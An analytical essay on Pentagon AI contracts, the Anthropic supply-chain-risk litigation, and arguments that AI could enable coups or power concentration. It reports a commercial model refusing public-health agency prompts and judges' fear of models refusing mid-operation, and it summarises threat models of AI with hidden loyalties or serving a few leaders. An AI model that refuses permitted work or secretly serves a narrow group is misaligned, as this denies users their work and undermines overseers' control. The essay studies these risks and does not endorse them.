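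In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) said the contracts would apply the companies' technology and talent to national security problems. The sums were small for both the Pentagon and the companies. If Anthropic received the full amount over two years, it would get $100 million a year, just over 0.1 percent of its annualized sales as of October 2026. The companies probably valued the contracts more for access to a much larger market and to the military's planning.

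### What the contract records contain

The Pentagon disclosed little about the contracts until The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements that involve much more than selling software.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would give the armed forces an advantage or improve their decisions in areas including combat, intelligence and logistics. The Pentagon later expanded the work, but the government blacked out its descriptions of the additions. The prototypes became the basis for tools that the military now uses on classified networks.

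The contracts allow the companies to receive sensitive information for this work, such as test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. A company that knows what a mission requires can build a more useful model for it. It also learns what the Pentagon may want to buy next, which a competitor without a contract does not know.

In return, all four companies agreed to comment on the department's strategies for frontier AI, brief it on what their models can do and where the technology is heading, and send engineers and policy experts to exercises that simulate real-world situations. They are also supposed to forecast the risks of future models. Google's tasks include seminars on using AI responsibly and briefings on how US adversaries use AI.

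Under a February 27, 2026 amendment to its contract, OpenAI is to place engineers within the military to help government staff install and use its system. These engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on oversight of the system. The records released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so this does not show that they accepted less oversight.

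Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects most to the risk forecasts. She thinks companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products and tend to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. A supplier that warns of rapid progress abroad gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more from it, though the warning may be correct.

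### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes. One released document, labelled P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI accepted this language, it agreed to give the military models with weaker safeguards.

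The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* presents evidence on whether OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's request. The Intercept had asked for only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. The government's lawyer initially confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. In a separate document signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

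Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation. The lawyer then said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but its text is blacked out.

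OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for such models, but it remains unproven that OpenAI agreed. Publishing the signed version of P00003 would mostly settle that question. The February 6 signature is a reason to doubt the denials, but officials could have released the wrong file under the right number. In either case, the clause is evidence of a customer trying to change a company's product, not of a company imposing its wishes on the military.

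### Classified networks and undisclosed terms

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts within 180 days. The term lets the government use a model for all legal purposes, even those the supplier's usage policy forbids. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon removed it as a supplier, and a federal appeals court has backed the removal, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

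On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will provide AI for "lawful operational use". Their systems can run on networks for secret data and on the most highly classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026).

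The department said it wanted to prevent "vendor lock", and buying from eight companies should help. Faster security reviews may help even more. PYMNTS relays reports that approval for classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. Suppose a command needs a model for two years, a better one would gain it $1 million a month, and switching would cost $10 million. If approval takes 18 months, the command can use the new model for only six months and gains $6 million, which is less than the cost of switching, so it should keep the old one. If approval takes three months, it gains $21 million and should switch. The danger is that officials will speed up reviews by testing less.

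Investments and cloud contracts between the eight suppliers also make them partly dependent on each other. If one cloud provider failed or withdrew its service, the Pentagon might lose several of its options at once.

In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the agreements. Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about their terms, and requested the full contracts by July 20. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them limits that it denied to Anthropic. She also asked what provisions the contracts contain on surveillance and autonomous weapons, whether AI helps select targets, and how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models.

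Warren also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not released a model. One of Reflection's investors is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The connection justifies the question but does not show that anyone did Reflection a favour. The department may have wanted an American alternative to the large developers. Its selection criteria would help show whether Reflection met the same standard as the other companies.

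### Three kinds of influence

A supplier could influence how the military uses a tool, what the military comes to want, or government policy in general. A company might have a great deal of one kind of influence and none of the others.

The disclosed terms give OpenAI little say over how the military uses its models, and Sam Altman told the company's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that the problem is who interprets the limits on that use. OpenAI's contract ties them to existing law, which the Pentagon applies first, and a company that disagrees would usually get a remedy only afterwards. The contract also bars only intentional surveillance of Americans, so the two sides could dispute whether the ban covers information about Americans that turns up during another task.

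OpenAI has some technical control over how the military uses its models because they run in a cloud where it can monitor use and install filters that block requests. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, suggests that this control could restrict the military more than the written bans Anthropic asked for. A developer can also change a model's behaviour remotely. AI Now Institute quotes Khlaaf on an incident in July 2025 when xAI altered the instructions for its Grok model, which then praised Adolf Hitler. She argued that such power gives companies far too much control over military systems. The records do not show whether any company has used this power against the Pentagon's wishes.

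The evidence that AI companies are in a position to shape what the military wants is much stronger than the evidence that they have done so. They comment on its AI strategies, forecast risks, teach its staff and learn its plans, and OpenAI's engineers can work alongside the people who use the tools. An officer who has seen a supplier's demonstration may ask for something that only that supplier makes. But a contract that requires a company to give advice does not show that the military followed the advice. Proof of influence would require versions of a strategy document from before and after a company commented on it, or a technical requirement that copied the company's suggestion and excluded its rivals.

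The cooperation that The Intercept describes concerns military AI, not legislation or the regulation of the companies. The records are heavily redacted and may contain more, but what The Intercept has reported does not support a claim of influence over policy in general. Such influence could still develop. If the Pentagon began telling Congress that a safety law would disrupt the tools it relies on, its suppliers would have a powerful ally they had not had to pay. So far, dependence has not made the government timid toward its suppliers, and a company that can cause serious disruption may still not be free to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude in early 2026 that officials planned to use government powers to keep it if Anthropic withdrew it.

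### Why armed forces buy from these companies

The simplest argument for these contracts is that the military could not build comparable models at a reasonable price. Anthropic alone has committed about $900 billion to computing over several years, close to the Pentagon's annual budget. The companies also employ most of the people who know how to train such models. Even a government laboratory with enough money would start years behind and need chips from the same suppliers.

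The Pentagon says its AI tools are already useful. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first five months, and it says many tasks now take days instead of months. Warren objected that the department had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success. The criticism is fair because heavy use does not show that the answers are accurate, though it does suggest that people find the tool of some value. Not buying AI also carries a risk, since a rival power might use it to plan faster or find weaknesses in US networks.

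Much of the cooperation in the records follows from the decision to buy. Engineers who know nothing about a mission will build poor tools for it, and officers need to learn from the developer where a model fails. Armed forces have similar relationships with the makers of aircraft and ships, but they can test those products once and then use them for years, while an AI developer may replace its model every few months.

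A government that needs the companies' models can still assess the risks itself. Khlaaf notes that independent tests have long been a core requirement for military systems. She argues that commercial models pose greater safety and security risks than models built for military use, and would probably fail the usual standards. The Pentagon could have its own staff check the companies' claims, but by the time it signed the four contracts in 2025, it had halved the office that oversees such testing.

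## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. The dispute over those two tested whether a frontier developer can refuse a government that depends on its product.

### From negotiation to removal

Anthropic already let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the talks in detail, mostly from undisputed facts.

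From December 2025 to early March 2026, Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For instance, the law may let an official read a stranger's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and compile a file on each person. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

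On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI services contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk declaration is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars or limits the product's use. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a security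 risk and the second treats it as essential to national defence.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

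Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both suits on March 9.

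| | Section 3252 (enacted in 2010) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| View of the Pentagon's motive | It punished Anthropic for public criticism | It responded reasonably to Anthropic's restrictions |

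In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition, which covers an adversary who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced his decision.

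The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on military systems, and that the military tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but its lawyers said Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

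Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from those suppliers only in its questions and public criticism. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects, and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. She blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

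The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon's judgement much more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

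In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job. It rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that urgency justified excluding Anthropic immediately.

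Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's main practical concern, the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic's two bans could not have caused such a shutdown, because they were contract clauses that the company had no technical means of enforcing. But developers also train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal can come at a bad moment. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The judges' concern is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models, so it is a better argument for testing them all than for excluding one company.

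Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority's broad reading worries other contractors too. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing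 En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

The majority has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, and a supplier can endanger a system without being an enemy. But most software licences restrict use in some way. If a restriction the customer dislikes is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the secretary could exclude almost any software company.

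On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By November 20, the court had not decided and the two sides had not settled. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The split leaves Anthropic in roughly the position MeriTalk described in April. It cannot supply the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies can buy from Anthropic and contractors can use Claude in their other work.

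### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, Michael told reporters. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which had run out at the beginning of September. Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses in operations, had switched months earlier.

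Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. He had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and offered no measurements, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality. Another official told Vincent that people could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But this official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, and did not say the rival models were worse.

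The move took more than six months, even with a presidential order and rivals eager for the work. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Anthropic could have caused serious trouble during those months by withdrawing Claude immediately, but it had offered an orderly handover, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

The government still wanted Anthropic's products where they were hardest to replace. In April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. Around that time, news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. The department had just declared Anthropic a danger to its systems. Also in April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. If the model had no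 close rival then, as this interest suggests, Anthropic kept some leverage even while the Pentagon was removing Claude.

### Leverage depends on substitutes

Suppose the Pentagon wants to use AI for a purpose that makes suppliers uneasy, and each supplier would refuse with a probability of 0.3. If only one company makes a good enough model, it can block the use 30 percent of the time. If several companies do, the Pentagon is stuck only when all of them refuse. If they decide independently:

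chance that all refuse = 0.3^(number of suppliers)

Two suppliers would together block the use 9 percent of the time, three would block it 2.7 percent of the time, and four 0.81 percent. Each company is as willing to refuse as before, but its refusal is much less likely to block the use.

In reality, each company's decision depends partly on what the others do. The companies might agree on a common limit, such as an industry standard against fully autonomous weapons, which would give four suppliers as much power to block a use as a single supplier. The government might also punish the first company that refuses. If the Pentagon asks the companies in turn, the probability that each of the other three refuses might be only 0.1 if the punishment frightens them, but might rise to 0.6 if it angers them.

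| How the four suppliers decide | Chance that all four refuse |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% |
| Together half the time, independently otherwise | 15% |
| Always together | 30% |
| In turn, after punishment of the first frightens the others | 0.03% |
| In turn, after punishment of the first angers the others | 6.5% |

The events of 2026 fit the case in which several suppliers have no common limit. OpenAI made a deal within hours, and by May eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks. This doesn't prove that the companies agreed out of fear of punishment, because even before he punished anyone, Hegseth had said that the other vendors had no objections. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but their employers decided what the Pentagon could buy.

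The number of suppliers also depends on how much time the customer has. In February 2026 the Pentagon relied on Claude alone for some of its most sensitive work, and by September it had replacements. A company is therefore best able to impose a limit before its customer has approved a rival, and the limit may not last long once the customer starts looking for one.

Anthropic could afford to lose its 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which was small next to its sales. But the company estimated that the government's wider measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions.

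Hegseth's order to contractors could have done more damage than that estimate suggests. Taken literally, it would have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply the military, from doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware, much of it from these companies, so it might have been unable to run Claude. The concentration of computing in a few firms therefore gave the government power over a developer. Lin's orders prevented the government from using that power, but a company in Anthropic's position could not have counted on winning in court.

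### A private veto or a public punishment

The best argument for the Pentagon's position, whether or not the two bans were wise, is that neither voters nor Congress can remove a company's chief executive, while voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it. If one supplier is allowed to rule out autonomous weapons, another with factories in a country that threatens an ally might rule out defending that ally. Armed forces also need to know before an operation whether their tools will be available.

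*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes a moderate version of this argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier that takes the work and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael said that Anthropic went further in a December 2025 meeting, telling him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception to a ban. Such a requirement would come close to giving Anthropic a veto over operations. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company may have offered to consider exceptions as a way to make its bans more flexible.

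On the other side, a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and it is ordinary prudence to refuse to sell the model for a task it can't do safely. The refusal doesn't stop the customer if it can buy from someone else. Allowing any lawful use is also a weak limit when the law was written before the technology existed. If the state could use the Defense Production Act to remove a company's restrictions, those restrictions would protect people only as long as officials agreed with them.

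Punishing a company for its public statements also harms the public, which learns about the dangers of AI partly from the people who build it. In another brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. The threat of punishment also matters for regulatory capture, because a company that fears losing its government business may stop giving lawmakers advice that officials dislike.

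A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, either side could have conceded on the bans without giving up much. They could not agree on who would decide the doubtful cases, such as a search of foreign communications that also collects millions of messages from Americans.

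Both positions allow the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon leave, and Lin's order allowed it to do so. The positions differ on what else the government may do. Keeping Claude out of contractors' military products is fairly easy to defend, because otherwise restrictions the Pentagon had rejected could be hidden in a tool it bought from Palantir. But the Pentagon could keep Claude out through ordinary contract terms, without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

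Forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic is much harder to defend, since it has nothing to do with the safety of military systems, and the government's own lawyers did not try to defend it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* reports that they told the court contractors could use Claude for other work. They said the designation under the 2010 law would not even stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system. This is hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

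### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces had far fewer alternatives when they came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The first terminals arrived within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and soldiers used them to communicate and to operate drones. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on Russian ships. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation of the war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

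No other satellite network could offer Ukraine a comparable service on that scale, so SpaceX could block a use by refusing to support it. Ukraine also had no legal power to threaten SpaceX, an American company, with a designation, a ban or an order to supply, and it kept using Starlink after the refusal. The United States had legal power over Anthropic and could also turn to rival suppliers. Without those rivals, it might have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and trying to compel the company, as Hegseth had threatened.

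SpaceX and Anthropic also exercised control differently. Musk decided about a particular operation when Ukraine asked for coverage, and SpaceX could enforce his decision by leaving the coverage off. Anthropic set its limits in writing beforehand and could not turn Claude off. The appeals court's fear that a tool might stop working in the middle of an operation therefore applies more to Starlink than to Claude. It may also apply more to ChatGPT, one of Claude's replacements, than to Claude, because OpenAI can filter the military's requests.

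## Arguments that an AI company could seize or share state power

When SpaceX refused a government's request near Crimea, it controlled one use of its product. Some researchers think AI could eventually give a few people, perhaps the leaders of an AI company, control of the state itself. The most developed version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders of frontier developers, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use AI to attempt a coup, which is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by a small group. The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed at the time.

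### The argument for AI-enabled coups

The argument starts from the fact that rulers need other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or warn the public. If a plan needs n people, and each independently has a probability p of exposing it, then:

chance that somebody exposes the plan = 1 − (1 − p)^n

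If each person involved independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing a plan, one that needs 1,000 people is almost certain to come out. The chance is 63 percent with 100 people and about 10 percent with ten. Real people influence each other, so the exact figures mean little, but a leader who needs fewer helpers faces less risk of exposure.

The next premise is that AI could replace most of these helpers. Forethought means systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and can control robots. It estimates that by 2030 one developer might run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of such a system. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people.

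This estimate assumes that AI will need no more computing power than a human brain to do the same work, and that computing power will keep growing very fast. If one H100 chip matches one brain, a common but very rough assumption, OpenAI could have run 1.7 million copies of such an AI at the end of 2025. By the end of 2030, it could run over 1.7 billion if its computing power quadrupled every year. If its computing power only doubled every year, it could still run about 55 million, more than 30 times Amazon's workforce.

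Developers could train an AI workforce to obey the law or to answer to many people, but Forethought describes three ways it could come to serve a few.

One risk is that military AI could be openly loyal to one leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a plausible reason to demand that military AI obey presidential orders. The designers would also have to decide what the system should do when an order might be illegal, or when a court and a president disagree about the law. In a war or other emergency, they might have little time to get this right.

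An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or ministry while working for someone else. Forethought thinks a chief executive is best placed to arrange this, because company leaders have great power over how their models are made. If AI did most of the development work, few employees would be able to notice.

The third possibility is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the strongest models to themselves. Rising costs or a government takeover of AI development could leave only one or two leading developers. Security rules inside a company might then bar most employees from its most dangerous models but exempt the chief executive. Unlike the other two, this possibility does not require a government or army to adopt the AI first.

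If these premises hold, a small group could take power without winning over the people it would once have needed. The group would also be harder to remove, because strikes and mass resignations would no longer stop the government from working.

### A gradual shift of power

Power could also shift without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a gradual route through wealth and control of information. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people do more work and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have that reason to look after the companies instead. Elections would continue, but they might come too rarely to have much influence on an economy changing very fast.

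Control of information would make it harder for people to object. Companies could keep their best models secret, and AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended it. In a scenario Hadshar invented, a US president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models that run on one company's technology predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped without anyone threatening the president or staging a coup.

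The economic part of this route is a long way off. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz, which works out to about $7.4 billion in profit a year. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, it would owe about $1.6 billion, or 0.03 percent of the more than $5 trillion in annual federal revenue. Chip designers and cloud companies pay much more, but personal income and payroll taxes still provide over 80 percent of federal revenue. If that share fell steeply as AI companies' payments grew, it would be evidence that Hadshar is right.

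Influence through information is easier to imagine today, since companies already hold most of the evidence about their own models. Researchers could test whether models give biased advice by asking several companies' models about a bill that would hurt only one of those companies.

### What companies already decide

Exclusive access to powerful AI already exists to some extent. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. These partners, which included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase, could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model.

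The restriction was sensible, because a public release would have helped attackers before defenders had time to prepare. But it also let a private company decide which organisations got a head start. No agreed public rules governed the choice, so an organisation that Anthropic left out had nowhere obvious to appeal. Governments usually make decisions like this, for instance when they ration vaccines or license arms exports. Anthropic soon lost sole control over access, since US export controls covered the newer Mythos 5.

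Anthropic and OpenAI have also acquired knowledge of strategic value. On December 5, 2026, they revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

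Knowledge of encryption flaws can help its holder read other people's secrets, and intelligence agencies have long sought it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. The public could not judge the danger for itself, and official notices on December 2 conflicted. Three federal agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

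There was good reason to keep the later discoveries secret, because they concerned cryptography that people rely on now. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two earlier attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

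For a time, though, two companies knew something that most governments did not, and they chose which government to tell. They say they told that government promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check. The episode supports Forethought's claim that unreleased models can give a few people an important advantage. It is also evidence against a lasting monopoly, because two competitors made such discoveries at about the same time.

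### Who controls the companies

In June 2026, Sam Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). A company leader's ability to misuse exclusive access to AI depends partly on who can overrule or dismiss that person.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 share filing, its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to shareholders, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning they should not gain or lose money with the company.

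No single founder controls the special share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if most of the founders can't agree, and that it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four founders who agree can therefore decide most shareholder votes. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes it a weaker check than its power over the board suggests.

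The filing is less clear about who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule leaving this decision to the board. Founders helped choose the first trustees, so the trust's independence depends heavily on the people in it.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation with a 26 percent stake appoints and can remove every director of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety standards. But Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision, and many of the foundation's directors, though not the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sit on the company's board.

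Meta and xAI have weaker internal checks. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61 percent of Meta's votes, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, said in its May 2026 share filing that Elon Musk will be able to elect the whole board and decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Either man could replace a board that tried to dismiss him.

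These rules determine who runs a company, but they don't show who can use its strongest models without supervision. A founder might have unrestricted access despite having little voting power, or hold a majority of votes and still have to follow the same security rules as everyone else. Outsiders could compare companies' access rules only if the companies published them and let outsiders check them.

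### Which premises are forecasts

History supports the premise that rulers need many people. The others are wholly or partly forecasts, and different evidence would bear on each.

| Premise | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that would strengthen it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace soldiers, officials and company staff | Forecast | Important institutions work well with very few people | AI keeps needing many people to supervise and correct it |
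| AI will put a leader's orders above the law | Forecast | Governments adopt systems with such rules | Systems reliably refuse illegal orders in independent tests |
| AI can hide whom it serves | Experiments have produced crude versions | Auditors miss hidden loyalties that testers planted | Auditors regularly find them, even in the strongest models |
| A few people will have exclusive access to decisive capabilities | Restricted access exists, but a decisive lead is a forecast | The leader's advantage grows as AI does more research | Rivals keep matching new models within months |

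Forethought wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The discoveries of 2026 show that models have become very strong at hacking and mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could run a ministry or keep a population obedient.

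### Rivals, states and staff

To dominate a country with AI, a company would need better models than its rivals, and they would have to be unable to catch up soon. Forethought argues that even a short lead could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. In early 2026, closed models were about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If research became ten times as fast, a company with that lead could make as much progress as now takes 40 months before its rival sped up too.

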